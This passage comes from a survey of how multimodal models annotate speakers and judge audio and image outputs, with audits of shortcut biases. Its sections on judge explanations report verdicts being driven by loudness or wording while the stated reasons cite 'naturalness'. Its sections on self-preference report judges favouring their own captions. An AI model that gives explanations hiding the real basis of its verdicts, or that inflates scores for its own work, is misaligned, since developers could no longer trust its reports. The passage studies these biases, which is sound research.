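When the speaker is off-screen, models tend to attribute the line to someone who is visible. Chen and colleagues found that this lowered scores on clips with off-screen speakers, and newer models still do it. Films often cut back and forth between two people in a conversation, and the camera may show the listener while the other person speaks. In one such scene, a woman speaks two lines and the camera cuts to her listener during the second. Gemini 4 Argon attributed the second line to the listener. In another scene, a man speaks with his back to the camera, and the model attributed his line to a man whose face was visible.

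Ji and colleagues selected these examples to show their own model doing better, so they are evidence that the failure still occurs, but not of how often. DiaCap makes the same mistake elsewhere. In a phone video, a girl asks her mother where she is going, and the mother answers from off-screen. DiaCap described only one speaker and attributed the mother's answer to the girl, the same error a developer would fear in the hallway clip.

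A person may also start speaking while the camera shows somebody silent, and appear only after a cut. To attribute the opening words correctly, a model has to recognise that the same voice continues after the cut. This was one of three kinds of scene from which Ji and colleagues chose clips for people to correct.

The other two kinds were scenes with several visible faces and scenes where the speaker's mouth is hard to see. Chen and colleagues found that scores on single-shot clips fell steadily as more people appeared on screen. In edited clips, it made little difference whether two people were visible or several, probably because editors cut to a close-up of whoever is talking. This would explain why REF for three or more speakers is in the high 60s in edited clips and near 40 in single shots. Results on home videos or security footage are likely to be closer to the lower figure, because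 nobody has edited the footage to make the speaker obvious.

Gemini's default of one frame per second makes small faces even harder. DiaCap used four frames per second, but its training was also different, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the extra frames helped.

When the picture is unclear, models can use voices to tell who is speaking, but they do so unreliably. Chen and colleagues found that scores dropped significantly when a clip had speakers of the same gender, whose voices are usually more alike. The drop would be smaller if the models compared voices carefully.

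A model may separate the speakers correctly and still describe them too vaguely to tell apart. In a laboratory scene, DiaDem called two different men "man in a lab coat", and the second man's lines were attributed to the first. That label doesn't identify which man spoke, whether or not the model had matched each line to the right face.

### Following the meaning instead of the voice

In most conversations, a model can guess who is speaking from what they say. For example, the answer to a question probably comes from someone other than the person who asked it. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *HEAR Who Said What*, tested how far models depend on such guesses. They wrote about 2,400 multiple-choice questions, with five options each, about 887 recordings of meetings and online videos with an average of four speakers.

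Some questions test whether a model can recognize a voice when the meaning of the words gives little help. The model reads a line from the recording and chooses which of five voice samples belongs to the person who said it, or it hears a voice sample and chooses the line that person said. The samples come from outside the test clip.

| Model version | Line to voice | Voice to line | Same speaker, original clip | Same speaker, both clips |
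|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 94.1% | 86.4% | 96.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 73.9% | 60.1% | 91.9% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4o-audio preview | 60.3% | 43.5% | 80.0% | 15.7% |
| Guessing at random | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 4.0% |

The last two columns come from a different test. The model is given a line and has to find another by the same speaker, first in the original recording and then in an altered copy. In the copy, a speech synthesiser speaks one important line in another participant's voice. The words and their order stay the same but the correct answer changes, so a model that ignores voices cannot answer both versions correctly.

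Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 96.2% of the originals but got both versions right in only 47.6% of cases, so its accuracy on the altered clips alone was between 47.6% and 51.4%. Lee and colleagues conclude that even the Gemini models rely partly on the meaning of what is said. The conclusion is persuasive because the same model matches voices well when a question requires it. It can distinguish speakers but often fails to do so when the conversation suggests an easy answer.

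The artificial voices may explain some of the drop. Lee and colleagues checked by ear that each synthesised line sounded like its intended speaker, and used software to confirm that the words were intact. They also trained an open model on 60,000 questions, many about voice-swapped clips from a different synthesiser. This model got both versions right in 70.8% of cases, although it was worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro at plain voice matching. A much better score is therefore possible on the altered clips, though training on synthetic voices may have made such voices easier for this model to recognise.

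Labelling errors will therefore concentrate in unusual conversations. If the woman in the hallway asks whether the door is locked and then answers herself, Gemini may well attribute the answer to the man. The transcript would look natural, so someone who read it without listening to the recording would have no reason to question it. If many labels had this error, a student model would be trained on conversations in which speakers alternate more regularly than they did in the recordings.

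An earlier study, *M3-SLU* (Kwon, Kang and colleagues, 2025), is weaker evidence because its sample had only 100 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash listened to conversations and decided whether the same person had made two statements. It was right 54% of the time, when guessing would be right about half the time. With a sample this small, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 44% to 64%.

The test also requires more than hearing. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, scored only 58% on perfect transcripts with the speakers already marked, while Mistral 24B scored 65% on imperfect machine transcripts. Because Llama was told who was speaking, its errors must come from some other difficulty, such as following the question. Kwon and colleagues therefore go too far in taking the results as proof that models cannot tell speakers apart.

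Tests on familiar people can overstate how well a model identifies speakers. *Multimodal Conversation Structure Understanding* (Chang, Cramer and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 200 scenes from four television series, including *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. The model received the video, the transcript, a cast list and captions naming the faces on screen. It named the right speaker for 78.6% of lines, while pairs of people agreed on 97.6%. When the researchers replaced each character's name with a random letter in the cast list and face captions, the model's accuracy fell to 13.7%.

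Chang and colleagues suspect that the model had relied on what it had learned about the shows. Arbitrary letters are also harder to track than names, which could explain some of the fall. But a simple program that always chose the face visible most often during a line was right 34.7% of the time. Gemini did much worse, so it made little use of the link between the captioned faces and the voices.

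This version of Gemini is old, and newer ones may connect faces and voices better. The experiment is still a good reason to test an annotator model on people it is unlikely to recognize. A developer who tests it on scenes from *Friends* could overestimate its accuracy on family videos.

### Long recordings

Recent models seem to handle a few minutes of speech almost as well as a few seconds. Ji and colleagues measured a REF of 69.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 71.6 for Gemini 4 Argon on DVDBench, whose English videos average 84 seconds and run up to five minutes. Both scores are close to those on the shorter DiaDemBench clips.

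Meetings are much longer and usually have worse sound. Peng and colleagues, at Microsoft, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro produced badly wrong timestamps and sometimes invented content on long recordings, so they cut the recordings into 240-second pieces before giving them to Gemini. These are the results on three sets of meetings, with the difference between cpWER and WER as a rough guide to attribution errors.

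| Meetings | Gemini version | WER | cpWER | Difference | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISHELL-4 (Mandarin) | 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 31.6% | 9.2 | 15.3% |
| AISHELL-4 (Mandarin) | 3 Pro | 22.8% | 27.4% | 4.7 | 22.0% |
| AMI, headset microphones (English) | 2.5 Pro | 18.5% | 29.6% | 11.1 | 23.5% |
| AMI, headset microphones (English) | 3 Pro | 17.6% | 22.3% | 4.7 | 46.2% |
| AliMeeting (Mandarin) | 2.5 Pro | 27.4% | 41.6% | 14.2 | 31.6% |
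| AliMeeting (Mandarin) | 3 Pro | 26.8% | 32.8% | 6.1 | 38.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro transcribed the words about as accurately as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and roughly halved the extra error from attributing them to speakers on all three sets. However, its diarization error rate (DER) was higher on all three, and almost double on AMI. Since it was better at assigning words to people, the higher DER must come mainly from its timestamps. Upgrading from 2.5 Pro would therefore have improved a dataset's speaker labels but made its record of when each person spoke less accurate.

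VibeVoice-ASR, Peng and colleagues' own specialised model, processed each recording whole and had a DER between 6.8% and 11.9% on these sets. Its main advantage was again in timing, since its cpWER on AISHELL-4 and AMI was only about two points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's.

Other results suggest how much cutting the recordings helped. Yu and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on AISHELL-4, whose recordings last about 38 minutes, apparently without dividing them. Gemini's character error rate was 42.7%, compared with 22.4% in Peng and colleagues' test on short pieces. The teams may have prepared the audio and text differently, so length may not explain the whole difference. Attributing words to speakers added a similar amount of error in both tests, 10.7 and 9.2 points, so most of the additional error on whole recordings came from getting the words wrong.

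A recording's length alone does not cause failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error rate of 7.4% on podcasts that averaged 44 minutes, and attributing words to the wrong speaker added just 2.9 points. Podcast guests usually have good microphones and mostly take turns, unlike people in meetings.

Yu and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro had a different problem with long recordings: it often failed to keep to the required format, which gives a speaker and times for each line. But on film and television clips averaging under 12 seconds, its speaker-attributed error rate was 14.7%, compared with 24.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A trial on a few short clips would therefore have favoured the newer model without revealing its formatting failures on longer recordings, such as an hour-long meeting.

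Cutting a recording into pieces reduces these failures, but the speakers must then be matched across pieces, because the second speaker in one may be the fourth in the next. For DiaCap, Ji and colleagues used pieces of 50 to 60 seconds that overlapped by 20 seconds, and matched speakers by the lines that appeared in both pieces. Someone who is silent during an overlap can't be matched this way, and a person who returns after half an hour may be labelled as a new speaker.

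Models can also fail on short pieces of audio when the sound is poor. In *TagSpeech*, Huo, Shao and Zhang (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on continuous stretches of meeting talk recorded by a distant microphone. Formatting mistakes or invented text made its output unusable for 2.1% of the English stretches and 31.9% of the Mandarin ones. Huo and colleagues chose that older version because Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro got stuck in loops of invented text more often.

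Their other scores exclude failed outputs, as they acknowledge, so Gemini's true performance on the Mandarin meetings was worse than its speaker-attributed error rate of 59.0% suggests. On the English meetings, where few outputs failed, Gemini's DER was 45.2%, compared with 23.1% for a conventional combination of a diarization program and a speech recogniser. But Gemini had the better cpWER, at 36.2% against 43.6%. A developer who needs both speakers and times from such recordings has good reason to take the words from Gemini and the timing from a specialised tool.

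## Do judges use the sound and picture, or easier cues?

In tests of speaker attribution, Gemini models often relied on the meaning of a conversation even when they could tell the voices apart. Judges can make the same kind of mistake, and high agreement with people does not rule it out. If the better recordings in a test are also louder, a judge that rewards only loudness will still tend to agree with people.

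A controlled audit can test whether a judge uses the sound and picture or relies on easier cues. Researchers change one property of a recording or picture, keep everything else the same, and check whether the verdict changes. It should change if, for example, the picture no longer matches the answer being judged, but not if only the volume is different. Where the right response is debatable, researchers can also ask people and compare their responses with the judge's.

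### Louder, richer, happier

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) audited six judges of speech quality: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four specialised judges built on Qwen2.5-Omni. Five can compare two clips, while the sixth only gives scores.

The team tested loudness with 80 synthesised sentences, all at the same level, and copies that were 3 or 6 decibels louder or quieter. Adding 6 decibels roughly doubles the height of the sound wave and changes nothing else. To test wording, they had the same synthetic voice read 149 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one plain (such as "Perth is used for other settlements worldwide") and one fuller. To test emotion, they used recordings of ten people reading the same 20 sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices, all at equal loudness.

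The judges compared each pair in both orders. A win for the changed clip counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so an average of 0.5 means no preference. Fifteen listeners also judged a sample of 60 pairs.

| Change to the clip | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average of five judges | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.578 | 0.612 |
| Richer wording | 0.664 | 0.701 | 0.707 | 0.547 |
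| Happy instead of neutral | 0.470 | 0.558 | 0.531 | 0.407 |
| Sad instead of neutral | 0.366 | 0.372 | 0.403 | 0.217 |

All five judges slightly preferred the louder clip. An average of 0.578 means that it won about 16 percentage points more often than it lost.

Richer wording had the largest effect, and the extra length does not seem to explain it. A plain clip padded with silence to match the richer clip's duration lost slightly more often than it won against the unpadded version (0.41). Repeating the plain sentence didn't help either (0.46), and the richer clip still beat the padded one (0.70). Gemini 2.5 Pro is a partial exception, since its preference for richer wording fell from 0.664 to 0.544 once the durations matched. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to ignore length barely changed its preference for richer wording, from 0.701 to 0.695.

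The result for happy speech is less secure. Three of the five judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred it, while listeners leaned towards neutral speech. But listeners heard only 15 of these pairs, and their preference was not statistically significant. The judges' averages come from all 200 pairs, so some of the difference between judges and listeners could be due to which pairs the listeners heard.

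### Is it an error if people do it too?

Listeners preferred the louder clip at least as strongly as the judges did. Huo and colleagues still call loudness a shortcut, because turning up the volume does not improve the speech. They are less critical of the judges' lower scores for sad speech, which listeners also marked down, because emotional delivery may reasonably affect how good a clip sounds.

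A judge should favour the louder clip if the developer wants to predict which clip listeners will choose, but this preference is an error if the developer wants to know which speech synthesiser is better. Checking the judge against listeners would not reveal the error, because listeners make it too, and a judge with the same bias would agree with them more often. A system trained on such scores could learn to produce louder speech rather than better speech. Developers can avoid this by equalising loudness before anyone judges the clips, as Huo and colleagues recommend.

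Stating the intended delivery in the instructions to both listeners and judges is a better fix than equalising emotion, which would defeat the purpose of expressive speech. A sentence about a death should sound sad, but a judge given the clip without context may well mark it down for being slow and flat.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

Five of the six judges explain their verdicts. Huo and colleagues searched these explanations for words that named the changed property and rarely found any, so a developer who reads them may not notice a shortcut.

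UniSRM, one of the specialised judges, preferred the louder clip at a rate of 57.5%. Loudness must therefore have changed at least 7.5% of its verdicts, the minimum if every change favoured the louder clip. Yet none of its explanations used words such as "loud" or "volume", and fewer than 1% mentioned amplitude, level or decibels. All of them used general terms such as prosody, naturalness or quality. By the same reasoning, richer wording changed at least 20% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts, but its explanations and those of two other judges mentioned length at most 3% of the time. The search for loudness terms covered only UniSRM, so Gemini's explanations might mention loudness more often.

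The judges did better at naming repetition, which is easy to notice. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned it in 27.9% of its explanations for repeated clips, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 5.7%.

Some explanations describe the sound accurately but misinterpret it. One specialised judge gave a neutral reading 9 out of 10 and a sad reading of the same sentence 2. Its explanation correctly described the sad voice as flat and slow, with noticeable pauses, but treated these features as signs of robotic speech and did not mention that the speaker might be sad.

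Earlier research mostly checked whether a judge's verdict follows from its stated reasons. An explanation that praises the louder clip's "natural prosody" and then picks that clip would pass that check. Huo and colleagues don't claim that such explanations are false, since a word search cannot show what the model computed. But a developer who reads them to learn why a verdict changed will usually not find out.

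### The same words in a different tone

Judges can also ignore cues that should matter, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when clipping made recordings harsh. They can also miss tone of voice, even though a voice assistant should answer an apologetic "I thought you did" differently from an accusing one.

*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* tests this with counterfactual audits, which keep the words fixed and change only the delivery. The researchers synthesised 189 short user messages, each in two contrasting emotions such as anger and sadness, and wrote a suitable reply to each version. The judge hears one version and chooses between the two replies. A judge that ignores tone will choose the same reply for both versions and be right half the time.

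Gemini 3 Pro was right 55.2% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%. Telling the models to focus on the user's emotion and prosody raised these figures to 65.3% and 60.1%. The five people who tried a sample scored between 62% and 100%, so some items were hard for people too.

The judges did much better when they heard both versions together and had to match each with its reply. With the same instruction, Gemini 3 Pro then scored 91.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 86.0%. The second recording adds evidence, but that alone would raise 65% only to about 71% if the evidence from each recording were equally noisy. A more likely explanation is that the judge leans towards one reply whatever the tone, which distorts its choice when it hears one recording but has no effect when it has to use both replies.

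The paper argues that the paired replies are too similar in quality to cause such a leaning. Its own check gives little support for this, because Claude Haiku 4.5's scores for the two replies typically differed by one point out of 5 on both relevance and naturalness.

The researchers also tested the necessary skills separately. They asked each judge to name the emotion, then gave it the emotion in writing and asked it to pick the better reply. Gemini 3 Pro passed both tests on about three-quarters of the items, but on 26% of those it chose the wrong reply when working from the recording. GPT-4o more often failed to recognise the emotion.

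Longer conversations were harder still. In these, the user's voice turned frustrated after the assistant failed in one of two ways, and the right reply depended on which. People chose correctly 88–92% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro was correct 51.6% of the time, about the same as guessing, even when instructed to track when the user's mood changed.

Newer judges still detect some kinds of error better than others. In *Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues, 2026), three linguists checked 860 synthetic utterances for ten kinds of error, including stress on the wrong syllable and a voice that changes partway through. The model judges, which included Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were best at detecting errors in individual words. Their performance depended on the prompt, and none reliably caught the full range of errors.

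### Pictures the judge hardly uses

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) reports a similar audit of 26 image judges. Each judge gives a score from 1 to 10 to an answer to a question about an image, then scores the same answer again after the researchers change something. In one test they replace the image with a black one, and in another with an unrelated picture. The image then no longer supports the answer, so the score should fall.

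They measure the fall as a share of the largest fall possible:

(y − ŷ) / (y − 1)

Here y is the original score, ŷ is the new score, and a rise counts as zero. A fall from 9 to 8 gives 0.125, and a fall from 9 to 1 gives 1.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Black image and no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.988 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.751 | 0.904 | 0.978 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.917 |
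| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.423 | 0.760 | 0.743 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 0.200 |
| Average of all judges | 0.287 | 0.516 | 0.547 |

GPT-5.1's result for black images is equivalent to lowering a score of 9 to about 7.5. Gemini 3 Pro did far better, so leading models of the same period vary greatly in how much they ignore the image.

The format may have stopped some judges from objecting, so Lee and colleagues repeated the audit with three judges that could answer "N/A". GPT-5 mini did so for 17% of the samples, but on the rest it penalised missing images and questions even less than before. Prompting it to inspect the question, image and answer separately slightly raised its average reliability across the benchmark's nine tests, from 0.612 to 0.645.

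Judges that make little use of the picture must be relying on something else, and Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, found that they favour whichever answer offers more information. In one example, the question was about the name of a park. The correct answer was that the picture doesn't show the name, but the judge preferred an answer with a made-up name, supposedly inscribed on a bench. When asked the question directly, the same model recognised that the picture didn't show the name.

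To measure this informativeness bias, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide, without the image, which answer in each pair was more informative. The bias is how much more often a judge agreed with people when they preferred the more informative answer than when they preferred the other one. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the first group and 26.3% of the second, a bias of 59 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 40.6 points. Among pairs of similar length, the bias was still 44.6 points for GPT-4o and 33.7 for Gemini. That fits the speech audit, where judges preferred richer wording but not longer clips.

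People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs, so a rule that always chose it would agree with them 68% of the time without using the picture. With the picture, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 66.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.6%.

Zou and colleagues also found that removing the image lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by only two points. On its own, this is weak evidence that the judge ignores pictures, because even a perfect judge would lose little if the text alone were enough to decide most pairs. Tests of sound have the same problem: in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that eight open models kept 60–72% of their scores on audio question-answering benchmarks without the audio. GPT-4o's 26.3% accuracy is much stronger evidence of bias, because guessing would have given 50%.

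The proposed remedy, BIRCH, has the judge correct both answers against the picture, merge them into one reference, and compare the original answers with it. This takes about twice as long. It raised GPT-4o's agreement with people to 75.8% and that of both Gemini models to 73.4%. On pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, GPT-4o's agreement rose to 45.3%, which is still worse than guessing.

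### Order, length and the choice of method

In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) looked for biases already known from text judging. They took pairs of spoken chatbot answers that people had rated equally good but that differed in length. Every model they tested preferred the longer answer. The study did not separate length from content, so this may be another case of judges rewarding extra information.

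The judges also received each pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a consistent verdict on 87.4% of the spoken answers and GPT-4o-audio on 89.8%, and both tended to favour the first answer when they were inconsistent. Order mattered far more when the task required close listening. Asked which of two clips had faster speech, GPT-4o-audio chose the second clip in both orders for 49.2% of pairs. Its accuracy was 46.9%, no better than guessing, while people scored 77.8%. Order also had more influence when two clips were closer in quality, so judges seem to rely on position when they can't tell which clip is better.

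The direction of the bias varies too. In the wording test by Huo and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the second clip in 71.8% of trials. In their emotion test, Gemini 3.1 Pro's preference for a clip shifted by an average of 0.68 depending on the order. Averaging the two orders cancels the bias but makes a real preference look weaker. If 68% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts followed position, the other 32% must have favoured happy speech at a rate of about 0.68 to produce the overall rate of 0.558.

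How a developer sends the clips can matter as much as which model they use. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could tell which of two clips had the same speaker as a third, and repeated each trial with the two clips swapped. With all the clips joined into one recording, Gemini 3 Flash chose the same position in both orders in 17% of trials and was right 88% of the time. With separate files, it did so in every trial and was right only 50% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-audio-1.5 also did so in every trial with separate files, and such a uniform result may point to a fault in how the test passed three files. Whatever the cause, a developer who never swapped the order would see only poor accuracy and might wrongly conclude that the model can't recognise voices.

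These errors matter less for ranking whole systems. Manakul and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 13 speech systems with three specialised prompts and took a majority vote. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.91 with the human ranking. Position and length effects partly average out over many comparisons if they affect every system equally, but length effects would not if one system usually gave longer answers.

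Pairwise judging often reveals a bias that doesn't show up in pointwise scores. SQ-LLM, another of the specialised speech judges, gave the original and louder clips identical scores out of 5, yet preferred the louder one at a rate of 0.591 in direct comparisons. A slight preference can't be recorded on a whole-number scale. When Huo and colleagues added a second of silence to each end of a clip, UniSRM's scores hardly changed, but in direct comparisons it preferred the padded clip at a rate of only 0.069.

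A bias can also appear in scores but not in direct comparisons. Adding half a second of silence to each end of a clip raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 0.59 points out of 10, but the model showed almost no preference when it compared the two versions directly (0.512). An audit that used only pairs would have missed this bias, so developers should test the method their pipeline will use, and preferably both.

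### When the prompt contains the wrong answer

Developers sometimes add a reference label to the prompt to guide the judge. Park and colleagues tested what happens when that label is wrong, using 240 recordings of actors expressing eight emotions. Gemini 3 Flash named the intended emotion 47% of the time from the sound alone and 96% of the time when the prompt included the correct label. The table shows how often judges repeated a wrong label, depending on where it appeared.

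| Judge | Before the question | After the question | In the system instruction | As a hint in the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 68% | 63% | 85% | 58% |
| GPT-audio-1.5 | 95% | 45% | 87% | 99% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 16% | 41% | 27% | 33% |

A judge that picked at random among the seven wrong emotions would match the wrong label in the prompt 14% of the time, and most of these rates are far higher. Moving the same label to a different part of the prompt more than doubled the rate for GPT-audio-1.5, so two developers who place the label differently could reach opposite conclusions about the same judge.

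A judge that can recognise what is in a recording is less likely to repeat a wrong label from the prompt, but it may still do so. Audio Flamingo 3 was the best of the six judges at recognising emotion from sound (68%) and one of the two that best resisted wrong labels. In another test, Gemini 3 Flash identified the language of every recording and never repeated a wrong language label. Audio Flamingo 3 recognised 99% of the languages unaided but repeated a wrong label 89% of the time when the label appeared as a hint in the rubric.

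### Giving a text judge measurements

If judges make poor use of sound, a developer could measure the sound with other software and give the results to a language model as text. *Hearing Between the Lines* does this with TRACE (Textual Reasoning over Audio Cues for Evaluation). For each of two spoken replies, software produces a transcript, quality estimates, emotion and accent scores, and measurements of pitch, loudness and speaking rate. A language model then compares the replies on content, voice quality and delivery, choosing the first reply, the second, "both good" or "both bad" on each criterion. A fixed rule combines the three verdicts into an overall one.

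The researchers compared TRACE with a judge that heard the audio and one that read only transcripts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash for all three. The last column, calculated from their counts of human labels, shows how well a judge would have done by always answering "both bad".

| Agreement with human labels | Audio judge | Transcript judge | TRACE | Always "both bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeakBench, delivery | 21.4% | 29.8% | 39.6% | 77.1% |
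| SpeakBench, overall | 61.1% | 62.7% | 68.6% | 17.1% |
| S2S-Arena, delivery | 37.7% | 35.4% | 48.1% | 55.1% |
| S2S-Arena, overall | 47.5% | 45.9% | 57.0% | 57.6% |

TRACE beat both alternatives in every comparison, and with GPT-4o it cost about a third as much as judging from audio ($4.16 against $12.53 for SpeakBench). On SpeakBench, the judge given the recordings was worse at assessing delivery than the one given only the words.

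The constant judge beats TRACE on delivery in both benchmarks and narrowly beats it overall on S2S-Arena, where people found most pairs unacceptable. Much of TRACE's advantage over the audio judge there came from picking a winner less often when both replies were bad. When people preferred one reply, TRACE identified it 73.5% of the time and the audio judge 86.7%. TRACE is useful for rejecting poor replies, but on this evidence the audio judge is better at choosing between replies when one is preferable.

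TRACE also depends on the software that supplies its measurements. Park and colleagues tested a similar arrangement by giving judges a written description of each emotional recording. Gemini 3 Flash identified 18% of the emotions correctly when the description contained only the transcript and acoustic measurements, little better than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Its accuracy rose to 80%, the same as the classifier's, when the description included the label from an emotion classifier. Accuracy fell to zero when that label was deliberately wrong, and adding the recording raised it only to 10%, although Gemini had scored 47% from the sound alone.

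TRACE may be less prone to copying, because it supplies scores for several emotions instead of a single label, and its judge has to decide whether the delivery suits the request. A developer should still first test the emotion classifier on the kind of speech TRACE will judge, since the language model may not correct the classifier's mistakes.

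## Do models favour their own output?

A judge can also favour a caption because it wrote it. Suppose Gemini and a GPT model each caption the hallway clip, and Gemini, acting as judge, prefers its own caption. This may be self-preference, but Gemini's caption may also be the one that correctly attributes the second line to the man. A strong model that graded fairly would still rank its own work first most of the time. To measure self-preference, researchers need an independent estimate of each caption's quality, and their results differ partly because they estimate quality in different ways.

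### Twelve models grade one another

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, tested whether models favour their own image captions, using a method called Philautia-Eval. They had 12 models write a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions from 0 to 100, once with human-written reference captions and once without, producing 1,296,000 scores.

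For each setting, the team averaged the scores into a table with a row for each model as writer and a column for each model as judge. To put strict and lenient judges on the same scale, they standardized each column by subtracting the judge's average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the judge's scores spread. They then standardized each row in the same way to remove differences between good and bad writers. Each cell now shows how highly a judge rates a writer compared with how the other judges rate that writer.

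Here is the calculation for three invented models. Judge C scores captions five points lower than judge A but otherwise agrees with it. Judge B scores captions 20 points lower than A but adds a ten-point bonus to its own. Each cell shows the raw score, the score standardized by judge, and the score standardized by writer.

| Writer | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 → 1.22 → **0.71** | 70 → 0.71 → −1.41 | 85 → 1.22 → 0.71 |
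| B | 80 → 0.00 → −0.71 | 70 → 0.71 → **1.41** | 75 → 0.00 → −0.71 |
| C | 70 → −1.22 → 0.71 | 50 → −1.41 → −1.41 | 65 → −1.22 → **0.71** |

The self-scores are in bold, and B's is the highest, so the method correctly identifies the biased judge. A and C also get positive self-scores, although neither gave itself a bonus. B's bonus raised its own average, which made its scores for A and C look low. By comparison, A and C seem to favour themselves.

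The final numbers also don't reflect the size of the bonus. They would be exactly the same if B had added one point instead of ten, because the last step divides by the spread of the row, which makes a tiny disagreement as large as a big one.

### Reading the self-scores

In the real data, all 12 self-scores were positive in both settings. These are seven of them.

| Model | With references | Without references |
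|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |

If no model favoured itself, each self-score would be about as likely to be negative as positive, and all 12 would be positive roughly once in 4,000 tries. The 12 positive scores are therefore good evidence that self-preference was common among these models. They are weaker evidence about any one model with a low score, since a neutral judge can score slightly above zero, as A and C did. Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias was relatively strong in both settings, while GPT-4o's was among the weakest in both.

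InternVL's 3.02 is close to the highest score the method can give. Twelve standardized scores add up to zero and their squares add up to 12, so one of them, z, is largest when the other 11 are equal:

z² + z²/11 = 12, so z = √11 ≈ 3.32

(Some software calculates the standard deviation differently, which would lower the limit to 3.18, but the study reports a score of −3.25, so it must have used the version above.) A score of 3.02 means that the other 11 judges largely agreed about InternVL's captions and that InternVL's own rating was much higher, relative to the differences among theirs. The score doesn't show the size of the gap in points, which could be half a point or 20 points.

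The self-scores also depend on which other models are on the panel and whether references are used. LLaVA-1.5 scored Qwen's captions unusually low, which widened the spread of scores for those captions and lowered Qwen's self-score. Without LLaVA-1.5, Qwen's self-score rises from 0.49 to 0.93. Molmo had one of the highest self-scores with references and the lowest without them. The study is therefore better at showing that self-preference exists than at ranking judges by fairness.

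Raw averages hint at the size of Gemini's bias. Gemini gave its own captions 80 out of 100 on average, while GPT-4o gave them 69. But Gemini's average for all captions seems to have been about 76, so it scored its own only about four points above that, and they may have deserved part of the difference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. It subtracts the rank a model gives its own answer from the average rank that outside judges give it, so a result of 1 means that the model ranked its answer one place higher than the outside judges did on average.

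### Why a model might prefer its own work

Some apparent self-preference may arise because a model misreads an image the same way when it writes a caption and when it scores that caption. Even an unbiased judge would miss such mistakes. In a caption for one image, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook pieces of wood for beehives and described a beekeeper who was not there. It then gave this caption full marks, while most of the other judges scored it below their own averages. DeepSeek-VL2 likewise gave its own caption 94 after mistaking a bow for a blowgun.

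Another possible cause is that judges favour familiar wording. A model generates text from tokens to which it assigns high probability, so it usually assigns high probability to its own sentences when judging them. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to the model. Koyama and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them.

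*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether familiarity explains self-preference by looking only at the outputs that were most predictable to each judge. The self-preference ratio, where 1 means no self-preference, was still 1.48 for programming tasks but only 1.03 for health questions, so familiarity can't fully explain the bias, at least for code. Self-preference was also stronger for outputs that the judge identified as its own.

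Models that share components or training data may favour one another's output. Four of Koyama and colleagues' 12 models were built on Qwen language models, and 9 of the 12 scores they gave one another were positive, the second-highest count among the 495 possible groups of four. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, which had inherited parts of its training pipeline. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, from unrelated companies, also favoured each other strongly. OpenAI does not disclose GPT-4o's training data, so the team could not establish why.

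### When the judge taught the student

A judge may also favour a student model that learned from its labels. Li, Sun and colleagues call this preference leakage (*Preference Leakage*, 2025). They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two smaller models on each teacher's answers. The teachers then judged the students against one another.

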